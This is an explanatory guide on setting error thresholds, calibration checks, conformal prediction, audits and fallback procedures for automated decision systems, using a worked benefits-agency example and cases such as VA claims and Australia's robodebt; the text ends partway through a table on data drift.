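# Failure thresholds and fallback procedures for automated decision systems: alerting staff and planning for continuity

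## How automated decisions are made and how they fail

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a case, or produces an assessment that staff use to decide. Governments use these systems for benefit claims, permits and entry to the country, banks use them to grant or refuse loans, and hospitals use them to rank patients by risk. Some apply fixed rules written by people, and others use a statistical model fitted to past cases. Both kinds will get some cases wrong, and both can stop working altogether. An organisation that relies on one therefore needs a failure threshold, the point at which staff stop treating its results as reliable, and a fallback procedure, a way of handling cases without the system.

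### From input to effect

Survivors' claims in the United States show how automated decisions are usually made. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly sum to families of veterans who died of a service-related injury or illness, and it began to automate these decisions in May 2020. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes the process. The software scans the application and the death certificate, extracts data from them and applies predetermined rules. If the claim meets every rule, the software can prepare the decision, authorise the payment and generate the letter to the survivor without any staff involvement. If the claim fails a rule at any stage, the software cannot refuse it and instead sends it to a member of staff, who handles it by hand.

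A loan decision works in much the same way, with a model instead of rules. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank whose developers run a machine-learning algorithm on the transactions of past customers who did and did not repay. The algorithm produces a model that estimates a new applicant's probability of repayment from their transactions, and the bank's system uses that probability to grant or refuse the loan.

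A system's output is the decision, score or recommendation it produces for one case. The output and its effect on the person are separate events. A refusal recorded in a database harms nobody until the letter goes out or the money fails to arrive, so the best time to catch a wrong output is before then.

The time available to catch an error depends on the degree of automation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains the rules for federal departments, counts a decision as fully automated when the system makes it on its own. A decision is partially automated when the system contributes to it, for example by giving an officer information, producing an assessment that influences the officer, or settling one step in a series. The directive covers both. Under full automation, an output can take effect within seconds. Under partial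 automation, a person is supposed to consider the output first, but an officer who accepts every score adds very little protection.

The directive does not cover software that only automates calculations or applies a plain legal criterion such as a minimum age of 18. That limit may be reasonable for a set of administrative duties, but such software can also fail. The Dayton Daily News article *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars* reported that a VA calculator had errors that lowered compensation for certain complex illnesses and injuries. The inspectors tested scenarios rather than real veterans' claims, so their finding confirms the fault but does not show how many people lost money.

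### The worked example

Imagine a benefits agency whose system decides claims for income support. Its numbers stay fixed throughout:

- The system handles 2,000 claims each working day.
- 4% of its outputs are wrong, which makes 80 a day. Some refuse people who qualify, and others pay people who don't.
- Staff can decide or review 300 claims a day between them. This is the agency's manual capacity.

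The 80 wrong outputs occur on an ordinary day, when nothing has broken, and nobody knows that day which outputs they are. Staff can review 300 claims, or 15% of the total. If they chose these at random, they would see about 12 of the wrong outputs (4% of 300), and the other 68 would take effect. More than 68 would probably take effect, because reviewers are unlikely to recognise every wrong output on sight.

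### Three kinds of failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults and failures as separate threats to a system. A fault is a cause, such as a bad line of code, and can stay in a system for months before a case triggers it. A failure is the incorrect service that results. Staff mostly learn of faults through failures, some of which are much easier to see than others.

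An **outage** is the easiest failure to deal with. The system produces nothing, officers' screens stay blank and claimants start to ring. The trigger for action can be a time limit on the outage, based on how long claimants can wait. The response is to move cases to staff and restore the system. Few wrong decisions go out, so few need to be reversed, but someone has to check the claims that were being processed when the system went down. In the example agency, 1,700 claims a day go undecided during the outage, and a manual backlog builds.

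In a **silent failure**, the system keeps running but produces wrong outputs. One cause is drift, a change in the cases, the data or the world that makes a system less accurate than it was in testing. Caetano and colleagues warn that accuracy may decline unevenly, so the average can look acceptable while the system performs badly for one group of claimants. Another cause is bad data. Software will accept an absurd income that a bank manager would query, unless somebody has programmed a check for it. Coding errors, as in the VA calculator, and rules that no longer match the law also cause silent failures.

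A timer can't detect this kind of failure, because decisions keep coming out on time. If the example agency's error rate doubled to 8%, it would still issue 2,000 outputs a day, but 160 would be wrong instead of 80. A random sample of 300 would contain about 24 wrong outputs instead of 12, but someone would have to check the sample against the right answers and count the errors to find out. The trigger therefore has to be a measurement. The agency also has to do more than in an outage, because it must both stop the bad decisions and find and correct (remediate) those that have already taken effect.

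The measurement has to cover the right things, and VA's did not. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that the department's software granted about 8,100 death claims between September 2023 and August 2024, and that at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. Evidence supported most of the grants. The most common defects were in the paperwork, such as incomplete lists of evidence and missing statements of the findings in the survivor's favour, which the law requires. At least 2% of decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. VA was running quality reviews throughout this period. Its checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had extracted data wrongly, departed from its own requirements or reached the wrong result, but it left out most of what the law requires of a letter, so a reviewer could complete it carefully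 and still pass an unlawful notice. The Inspector General's office closed its recommendation on the checklist in July 2026, but a broader one, to strengthen and monitor the automation, remained open.

A **disputed output** is one whose correctness a claimant or staff member challenges, and at that point nobody knows who is right. The agency's system gets 1,920 outputs right each day, and some of the people it correctly refuses will also object, so stopping the system over one objection would be absurd. Instead, a person reviews the case again whenever someone challenges an output, with no measurement needed.

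A dispute can also be the first sign of a silent failure. In April 2020, just before VA's automation went live, an analyst reported through the department's defect-tracking system that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The responsible office reasoned that the letter would mention the application and closed the report the same month without action. The inspectors found the same omission in decisions from 2023 and 2024. The office had considered only whether the notice would pass, and its conclusion turned out to be wrong for thousands of notices.

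### Why one error becomes thousands

Caetano and colleagues point out that a person who makes regular mistakes can affect only a limited number of customers, while a single error in an automated process can affect all of them at once. If every officer at the example agency misread the same rule on the same morning, the mistake could affect at most 300 claims that day, whereas the same misreading in the software could affect any of the 2,000.

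Automated errors differ from human errors in consistency as well as volume. When one officer misreads a rule and a colleague gets it right, two neighbours in identical circumstances get different answers and ask why. When software misreads a rule, it gives everyone in those circumstances the same wrong answer, including claimants who apply again, and that consistency can look like evidence of accuracy.

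Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, is the best-known case. The government matched tax records against welfare records to find people it had overpaid. Previously, staff had investigated some of the mismatches to establish whether a debt existed. The new system sent a letter and, if the person did not reply, recorded a debt against them. It calculated debts as if people had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Officials knew this was often wrong, and it was especially wrong for people with irregular work. According to Caetano and colleagues, the government later agreed to repay over 750 million Australian dollars and cancel more than 1.7 billion in outstanding debts.

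However, an error with one cause is easier to trace. Once staff find the faulty rule, they can in principle search the records for every case it affected, which they cannot do for a tired officer's scattered mistakes. This only works if the records show which rule produced which decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints body, warns in its guidance *Automated Decision Making* (2025) that correcting large-scale errors can still take a great deal of time and money, and wants agencies to plan for this before they switch the system on.

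### One wrong refusal, from flag to fallback

A claimant at the example agency earns 900 a month. The software misreads her payslip as 900 a week, compares that with a weekly limit of 400, and refuses her claim, one of 80 that day.

Suppose the system attaches an estimated chance of error to each output. (How far these estimates can be trusted depends on their calibration, the agreement between stated and actual error rates.) Her recorded income is four times last month's, so the estimate is high and exceeds the agency's **case threshold**, the estimated chance of error above which a person must review an output before the agency uses it. The system therefore marks the refusal with a **flag**.

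A flag alone does not stop the letter from going out that evening. Stopping it takes a **hold**, a state in which the output exists but has no effect until a person releases it. An **alert** is a message to a named person or role that calls for a stated action. Here, the alert goes to the **case officer** on duty, who reviews and decides individual claims and must compare the recorded income with the payslip before the end of the day. With a hold but no alert, the claimant would wait for her money while nobody worked on her claim. The case officer opens the payslip, corrects the figure and replaces the refusal with a grant.

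That settles her case but does not fix the cause. The officer has seen two similar cases that morning, and all three involve the same large employer, so he or she tells the **system owner**, the person responsible for the system's accuracy and rules. The system owner finds that the employer has moved the pay period to a different corner of its payslip. She orders a **stop**, which means that all or part of the system makes no further decisions. Here she stops only decisions on claims with that employer's payslips.

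The claims still arrive while the system is unavailable, stopped or not trusted, and the procedure staff use to handle them is called the **fallback**. The **continuity manager**, who maintains the plan for these periods and carries it out when needed, sends officers up to 300 claims a day, the most they can handle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a similar arrangement for outdated rules, in which decision-makers are alerted, the affected parts of the system are "turned off", and a trained officer can decide by hand and explain the decision to the applicant.

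Above them is the **senior official**, who answers for the service as a whole. If the system owner wanted to stop everything and leave 1,700 claims a day undecided, that official would decide. The Ombudsman advises that a law authorising automated decisions should name the position with ultimate responsibility, such as the head of the department. Caetano and colleagues write that when no one is named, managers tend to feel unable to answer for software they don't understand, and developers tend not to think they should answer for lending or welfare policy. In at least two consumer-lending cases before Australia's royal commission on banking, errors in automated systems lasted for a significant period, and no accountable person either noticed them or did enough about them.

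### A system that applies last year's law

Suppose the law raises the weekly income limit from 400 to 450 on 1 July and the agency doesn't update its system. The code has no bugs, the data are clean, and every output matches the specification. Is this a failure?

A system can follow its specification and still decide a claim wrongly, because the law determines whether the decision is right. This failure is silent, and the fault lies in the specification. Something similar happened in Australia, where a system wrongly froze payments for over two years after a change in legislation, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

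Most of the usual triggers miss this case. A fixed rule refuses a claimant on 430 a week, and there is no uncertainty for a case threshold to detect. Incoming claims look the same as June's, so checking for drift finds nothing. Sampling works only if the reviewers apply the new law, and a checklist based on the system's own requirements, like VA's, would pass every one of these refusals. Claimants may object, but an officer who checks the specification will tell them that the system is working properly.

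Whenever the law changes, someone has to treat the affected rules as suspect until a person has checked them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests placing alerts in the system as soon as a policy changes, and linking each rule to the section of the Act it is based on, so that staff can find the rules an amendment affects.

A full stop would do more harm than good, though. Anyone under the old limit is also under the new one, so the limit gives no reason to doubt the grants, and refusals above 450 also stand. Only the refusals between 400 and 450 are suspect, and holding those would be enough. Some of them will be correct, because a claim that arrives in July for support in June falls under June's law. For this reason, the Ombudsman advises agencies with backdated claims to keep earlier versions of their rules working. Applying an old rule is therefore a failure only when the law prescribes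 a different rule for the period of the claim.

New Zealand found a more unusual case in 2026. The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) describes how pensioners and veterans had their winter energy payments suspended when they missed the deadline for an annual check on people who receive support. The ministry had never intended this, but the legislation lacked the clause that should have exempted them. The suspensions affected 16,270 people, with arrears of up to 301 New Zealand dollars each. By the test above this was not a silent failure, since the suspensions followed the statute as written, but the ministry still restored the payments and paid the arrears. Comparing the rules with the statute could not have exposed the mistake, because the two agreed, so someone had to ask whether pensioners were meant to lose the payments for missing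 the deadline.

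## Setting the threshold for a single case

The case threshold determines which of the day's 2,000 claims the example agency uses its 300 reviews on. If it is too high, wrong refusals go out without review, and if it is too low, officers spend the day on claims the system got right. The usual way to choose it is to weigh the staff time a review takes against the harm likely to result from not reviewing the claim.

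### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong decision costs 200 units, counting both the harm to the claimant and the work of correcting it. A review costs 10 units of staff time, and reviewers get 1% of claims wrong.

Let p be the chance that the system's output on a claim is wrong. If the agency uses the output without a review, the expected cost is 200p. If an officer reviews the claim, the agency pays 10 for the review plus a 1% chance of a 200-unit mistake, which makes 12. The review is worth having when

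200p > 10 + (0.01 × 200), or p > 12/200 = 6%.

A claim with a 4% chance of error has an expected cost of 8, so it should go through. A claim with a 10% chance has an expected cost of 20 and should go to an officer.

Engineers call this the reject option, because the software may decline to decide. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for pattern-recognition systems, treating all errors as equally serious. Later researchers extended the rule to errors with different costs. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the modern version, in which the system abstains whenever the expected cost of deciding exceeds the cost of abstaining. The agency's cost of abstaining is 12, because it includes the reviewers' own mistakes.

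The threshold is the review cost divided by the error cost, plus the reviewers' error rate (10/200 + 1% = 6%). If a wrong refusal costs 400 and a wrong payment costs 100, the thresholds are 3.5% for refusals and 11% for grants, so the system sends refusals to an officer at a much lower probability of error. Review costs also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost for each case. A self-employed claimant's accounts might cost 40 to check, which would raise the threshold for that claim to 21% if an error still cost 200.

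The 1% is the weakest of these numbers because it rests on the assumption that officers are equally accurate on every claim. An officer who sees the system's answer first may just accept it. Suppose officers miss one in five of the wrong outputs they review and never overturn a correct one. A review then costs 10 + 40p, and the threshold becomes 10/160, or 6.25%. If they miss half, it rises to 10%. Reviews are worth less when officers miss more errors, so the agency needs to measure how often they do before it sets a threshold.

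### Where the chance of error comes from

A statistical model usually produces a probability. If it gives a claimant a 93% chance of qualifying and the system grants the claim, the estimated chance of error is 7%. Rule-based software produces no such number, but the agency can estimate one by training a second model on claims that officers have checked, to predict when the system will be wrong. Franc and colleagues give methods for this that work with any system, even one whose workings the agency can't see. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes running several models on the same claim and treating disagreement as a sign of doubt.

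The 6% threshold works only if the estimates are calibrated, whatever method produced them. To check this, the agency takes claims whose right answers it knows, groups them by estimated chance of error and counts the mistakes in each group. Suppose 500 of them had an estimated 4% chance of error, but the system got 40 (8%) wrong. Because 4% is below the threshold, all 500 would go out without a review, at an expected cost of 16 each, when a review would have cost 12.

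A common summary is the expected calibration error. It takes the gap between stated and actual rates in each group, weights it by the group's share of all cases, and adds the results:

expected calibration error = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |stated rate − actual rate|

A low total can hide a large gap in one group, and the gap that matters most here is the one at stated chances around 6%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains why. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the software should answer yes whenever the chance of yes exceeds 80%, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The agency can therefore concentrate its checking on claims with a stated chance of, say, 3% to 10%.

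When the estimates are off, the usual fix is to fit a correction on claims not used to build the model. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to outcomes, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Neither is safe to apply without testing. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tests both on five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Isotonic regression cut one model's calibration error from 0.345 to 0.022, while Platt scaling raised another's from 0.031 to 0.307. The test set had only 61 patients, so these figures are rough.

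### What the flags catch

With the threshold at 6%, the example agency's system flags 248 claims a day. It flags 56 of the 80 wrong outputs and 192 of the 1,920 correct ones, so only 23% of its flags are right. It misses 24 errors, which are 1.4% of the 1,752 outputs it doesn't flag.

Only 23% of flagged outputs are wrong, because the system flags 10% of correct outputs and there are 24 correct outputs for every wrong one. On cost alone, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 6%, but frequent false alarms can affect how carefully staff look at each flag.

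| Policy | Reviews a day | Errors that pass without review | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 80 | 16,000 |
| Review 300 claims at random | 300 | 68 | 17,200 |
| Review the flagged claims | 248 | 24 | 7,776 |

Reviewing claims at random costs more than reviewing none, because a random claim has a 4% chance of error and review breaks even at 6%. An agency still needs some random checks to measure the errors that the flags miss.

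Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction and measure it by coverage, the share of cases the system decides alone (here 87.6%), and selective risk, the error rate among those cases (here 1.4%). Lowering the threshold reduces both. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that automating nearly every case with low accuracy and automating hardly any cases with very high accuracy are both useless in practice.

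An agency can choose its point on this curve in three ways. It can assign costs to errors, as above; fix an acceptable error rate and automate as many cases as that allows; or fix the number of reviews and minimise the remaining errors. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected cost and refers those above a cut-off for review.

### When flags exceed manual capacity

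The 248 flags leave 52 of the 300 daily reviews for other work. If a change in the caseload pushed 400 claims a day above 6%, staff couldn't do all the reviews worth doing, so price would no longer determine the threshold. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers this situation, where the limit is how fast people can process referred cases.

The agency should rank the claims by chance of error and review the top 300. If the 300th claim has an 8% chance of error, the threshold rises to 8%. The 100 claims between 6% and 8% go through unreviewed, and at an average of 7%, about seven of them are wrong. Those errors cost 1,400 units, and reviewing the claims would have cost 1,200, so the shortage costs the agency only 200 units a day. The loss is small because these are the claims least worth reviewing, but it grows quickly if the threshold has to keep rising. At a threshold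 of 20%, each additional review would save 28 units (40 minus 12), which is a good reason to add reviewers.

Claims are hard to rank because they arrive throughout the day. If officers take flags in order of arrival, they may use up their 300 reviews by two o'clock and then miss a claim that arrives at three with a 40% chance of error. The agency can hold all flagged claims until the evening and then rank them, or set the threshold each morning from recent volumes. It also needs a rule for ties. If 200 claims share a score of 8% and there is room for 50, Franc and colleagues propose choosing among them at random.

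A person should approve and record each rise in the threshold, because software that fills 300 slots every day would show the same workload whether 300 or 900 claims were risky.

Ranking claims requires less accuracy than estimating the cost of errors. The scores only have to put riskier claims above safer ones, so a system that understates every chance of error by half can still send the right 300 to officers. But if the agency used those scores to estimate the errors among the remaining claims, its figure would be too low.

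### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers for each case. It can guarantee that these sets contain the right answer at least as often as the agency specifies, even if the model's own probabilities are poor. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*.

The agency sets aside some claims with known answers and computes a score for each that shows how badly the right answer fits the model's output. One simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. The agency then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For n claims and a tolerated error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 claims and α at 1%, that is the 990th smallest score. For a new claim, the agency lists every possible answer whose score is at or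 below the cut-off. The list can contain "grant", "refuse", both or neither, and the agency refers the claim unless the list has exactly one answer.

The guarantee is that, on average over all claims, the set contains the right answer at least 99% of the time. Automated decisions can still be wrong more than 1% of the time. At 2,000 claims a day, the guarantee allows 20 misses. If 400 claims get both answers, those sets can't miss, so all 20 misses could fall among the 1,600 claims decided automatically, an error rate of 1.25%. The guarantee also does not apply to any particular group of claimants, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns. Cresswell and colleagues explain that an agency can get a guarantee for each group by calibrating the groups separately, provided each has enough cases. A guarantee for every individual would require further assumptions about the data.

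The method relies on exchangeability, which roughly means that the old claims and the new one could have come from the same pool in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that can give recent cases more weight and so loses less coverage when the population changes. For a related method, *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a minimum coverage for independent cases of 1 − 2α − 2d, where d is the average distance between past and present populations on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. With α at 1%, the minimum is 88% if d is 0.05 and 58% if d is 0.2. Actual coverage may be much higher, but agencies can rarely measure d.

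It is hard to predict how much coverage a model will lose when conditions change. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models on supply-chain records from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on records from the next six months, and tested them on the period after July 2020. All eight prediction tasks went through the same upheaval, but coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one and 77.1 on another. Standard drift tests raised an alarm on all eight and did not separate the harmless cases from the serious ones. A model's reliance on a single input was a better sign, though it also gave two false warnings. An agency that calibrates once and then trusts the guarantee can't know in advance how large a risk it is taking. It needs recent checked cases to know whether the guarantee still holds.

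### Whether language models can estimate their own errors

A large language model can take a claim and generate text that includes both a decision and a statement such as "95% confident". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues against taking that figure at face value. The model generates the statement as text, and it has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

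The experiments mostly support caution about relying on a model's stated confidence, although the best models do fairly well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test (one with its analysis plan fixed in advance) of 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, while the true chance was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true chance was 92.0%.

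This pattern is bad for a referral rule because stated confidence is most inflated in the hard cases, where a person is most needed. The five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better. On the age task, the correlation between their stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Those six gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. A threshold of 6% can do little with such answers except separate "5%" from "10%".

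ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models three times each on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. A confident wrong answer at 90% scores 0.81. Guessing among four options and stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest, so an upgrade to a newer model is not necessarily an upgrade in calibration.

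The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has the same Brier score as the winner to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. This weakens the point the researchers stress, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The finding about the weaker models is more useful to an agency, because small, cheap models are tempting for processing 2,000 claims a day. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

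Models may be able to provide better confidence estimates. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence it states, and that using this signal to adjust the stated figure substantially reduced calibration error. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model to state its confidence. Most of the model's wrong answers came with high confidence before training and low confidence afterwards. Both methods require access to the model itself, which an agency that rents one from a supplier may not have.

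All of this evidence comes from test questions, so it does not establish the error rate on a payslip, and several of the models already have successors. An agency that uses a language model should collect the model's confidence ratings on a few thousand of the agency's own checked claims, adjust the ratings to match how often the model was right, and repeat this whenever the model changes.

### Triggers that need no probability

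Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a system to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous case is familiar, but its evidence supports both outcomes. An estimated chance of error handles these cases well. A novel case is unlike anything in the data used to build the model. Many models learn only the boundary between "grant" and "refuse", not which kinds of claim are common, so they can give a confident answer to a kind of claim that was absent from their training data. The remedy is a separate check that runs before the model and sends unfamiliar cases straight to a person.

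Simple rules do much of this work, and they suit rule-based software, which has no probabilities to begin with:

- A required item is missing, such as a payslip or a date of birth.
- Two sources conflict, for example when the payslip shows 900 a month and the tax record shows 3,900.
- The claim belongs to a type that nobody tested, such as income in a foreign currency.
- A relevant law has changed and nobody has yet checked the rule.

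Eniolade's study shows what happens without such rules. He tested the five kidney models on patients from the hospital in India that supplied the training data, then on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so he filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. Conformal coverage fell from 0.80–0.98 to 0.21–0.25, against a target of 0.90. One model still gave a single answer for every Boston patient, so a rule that refers only ambiguous cases would have referred none of them, although the answer was wrong for about three-quarters. He deliberately made the test severe, and the sample was small, but a rule to refer any patient with several missing inputs would have sent all 97 to a doctor.

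These triggers use up the same 300 reviews, so the agency should test on past claims whether each one predicts errors. A missing telephone number probably has nothing to do with errors, and a trigger for it would waste officers' time. An untested claim type has no past claims to test, so officers should review every new one until they have enough results to estimate the error rate. If they check 50 in a row and find no errors, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 6% (as a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of clean checks). If they find an error, they will need to check more claims to support the same limit.

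### A confident wrong output

The claimant in Section 1 was flagged because her recorded income was four times the previous month's. Suppose the software makes the same mistake with a man who has never claimed before. There is no earlier income to compare, the payslip is complete, and the system estimates a 1% chance of error.

Lowering the threshold won't help this claimant. At 1%, the system would flag a large share of all claims, and officers would gain nothing from reviewing claims with a true risk that low because they are wrong 1% of the time themselves. His claim's true risk is higher than the system's estimate, and the agency needs information that the system didn't use. Comparing the claim with the employer's tax record would expose the conflict, as would a rule that queries any weekly income equal to a common monthly income.

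To find errors nobody has anticipated, the agency can use its 52 spare daily reviews on randomly chosen claims without a flag. With 24 errors among 1,752 claims, that sample would contain about 0.7 errors a day, or 14 in a month of 20 working days. This is a slow way to find a particular mistaken refusal, but its main value is in helping the agency learn which kinds of claim the estimates get wrong, so that it can add a trigger or refit the model.

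### When the threshold refers one group more often

Suppose 400 of the agency's 2,000 daily claims come from people with irregular work, and the flags fall like this:

| | Irregular work | Other claimants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a day | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 150 (37.5%) | 98 (6%) | 248 (12%) |
| Flags that are right | 40 (27%) | 16 (16%) | 56 (23%) |
| Errors without a flag | 12 of 250 (4.8%) | 12 of 1,502 (0.8%) | 24 of 1,752 (1.4%) |

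The system refers irregular workers about six times as often as other people, and each referral can mean a longer wait for money. Raising their threshold until the rates match would make things worse for them, because their flags are right more often than other people's and their unflagged outputs are still wrong six times as often. If anything, they need more reviews. They also need quicker ones, and the agency needs to find out why its system handles their income so badly.

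In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) applied a single confidence threshold to models on five sets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or became less accurate. In one language task, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold became stricter, because the model was most confident on the cases it got wrong.

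The cause is often a shortcut the model learned from the data. A model that looks for fluid around the lungs in X-rays may learn to look for the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat it. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and they may be the ones nobody has treated yet. When Jones and colleagues trained models to perform about equally well on every group before any abstention, the threshold helped every group. This training requires group labels, which an agency may not have or may not be allowed to use.

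Equalising a statistic across groups can also make outcomes less equal when people make the final decision. Cresswell and colleagues ran preregistered trials on three tasks, giving some participants conformal sets (lists of possible answers) and others no help. The sets improved accuracy more for some groups than for others, and calibrating them to give each group the same coverage widened the differences. The researchers' explanation is that the harder group then gets longer lists, which are less useful to the person choosing. An agency should therefore compare the groups' final decisions and waiting times after review, since these can be very unequal even when referral rates or guarantees are equal.

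### Can an agency put a price on the harm?

The whole calculation depends on setting the harm of a wrong refusal at 200 units, the equivalent of 20 reviews. That is hard to accept when a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home. Franc and colleagues acknowledge a technical version of this problem, that errors and reviews may be measured in different units. The problem is also moral, because the agency pays for the reviews while the claimant bears most of the harm, so the agency has a reason to set the figure low.

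An agency can instead fix an acceptable error rate without putting a price on errors. This is easier to debate in public, and Franc and colleagues' result means that it leads to the same type of threshold. But the threshold still implies a price, which people outside the agency can't see. If a review costs 10 and reviewers err 1% of the time, a threshold of t implies that an error costs 10/(t − 0.01), which is 200 at a threshold of 6% and 1,000 at 2%.

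The objection also has a limit. In the formula, the implied cost of an error becomes infinite as the threshold approaches 1%, the reviewers' own error rate. So even if a wrong refusal were beyond any price, it would not make sense to refer a claim whose chance of error is lower than that. Treating the harm as priceless is still a reason to hire more and better reviewers.

A more practical reply is to try a range of values. At 100, 200 and 400 units, the threshold is 11%, 6% and 3.5%. If few claims fall between 3.5% and 11%, the exact value hardly matters. If hundreds do, the senior official should choose the value publicly, preferably after hearing from people who represent claimants.

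Neither reply deals with the worst harms, where an average price is the wrong tool. For these the agency can skip the calculation and always require a person to decide, for instance before it stops a terminally ill person's only income. VA's software for survivors' claims has a similar limit, since it can't refuse anyone. These reviews are required whatever the estimated chance of error, so the agency has to subtract them from its 300 before it sets the threshold for all other cases.

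## Setting the threshold for the whole system

The case threshold relies on the system's own estimates, so it can't show the example agency that the system has got worse. The software estimated a 1% chance of error in the case of the man with the misread payslip. If it began making the same mistake for 80 people a day, the number of flags would hardly change. The agency therefore needs a second limit, the **system threshold**, the measured level of error, change or complaints at which it treats the whole system as unreliable.

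Measuring errors is the hard part, because the right answers come late or never. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. The agency learns of a wrong refusal only if somebody looks at the claim again. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and learning the right answer the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine.

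### Audits, overturned decisions and complaints

The most dependable method is to pick the system's outputs at random and have officers decide those claims from scratch, without seeing its decisions. The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, written for agencies in New South Wales, Australia, recommends regularly setting aside a sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system.

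The officers must not see the output. If they saw it and accepted half of the wrong ones, the audit would report an error rate of 2% when the true rate was 4%. If the true rate then doubled to 8%, the audit would report 4%, which is the rate the agency considers normal.

The example agency has 260 spare reviews a week (52 a day) and uses 200 of them for this audit. It draws the sample from all 10,000 weekly outputs, flagged or not. About 175 of the 200 will have no flag, so the audit also provides most of the random checks described in Section 2. Officers get 1% of claims wrong, which adds about two false "errors" a week, so a second officer should settle each of the ten or so disagreements between officers and the software before it is counted. Even then, the audit misses any mistake that the officers share with the software, such as applying last year's income limit.

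Counting overturned decisions requires no extra reviews, because officers already review 248 flagged claims a day. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes tracking how often experts override a system for each type of case, and starting a targeted review where the rate is high. The hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds incident reports, IT tickets and the time staff take to deal with an output. A rise in any of these is worth investigating. A low override rate is harder to interpret, since the system could be right or the officers could have stopped checking.

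Complaints are the weakest guide to the error rate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presents practitioners' views from three workshops. One participant expected only unhappy users to answer feedback requests. The report also cites research showing that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much work or if they don't know they can. Claimants whom the agency overpays have little reason to complain. The agency can still watch for a jump above the usual weekly number of complaints, but it can't convert 30 complaints into an error rate.

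### Measuring change in the data

A statistical measure of the incoming claims is cheaper than an audit and available the same day. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the spread of some quantity now with its spread when the organisation tested the system. The analyst sorts cases into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

where p is a band's share of cases in the test data and q is its share now. The result is 0 if nothing has moved.

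Suppose the software begins to read one employer's monthly pay as weekly pay, and wrongly refuses 80 more people a day. They make up 4% of claims, and they move from the second income band to the top one:

| Weekly income recorded | Share in testing | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
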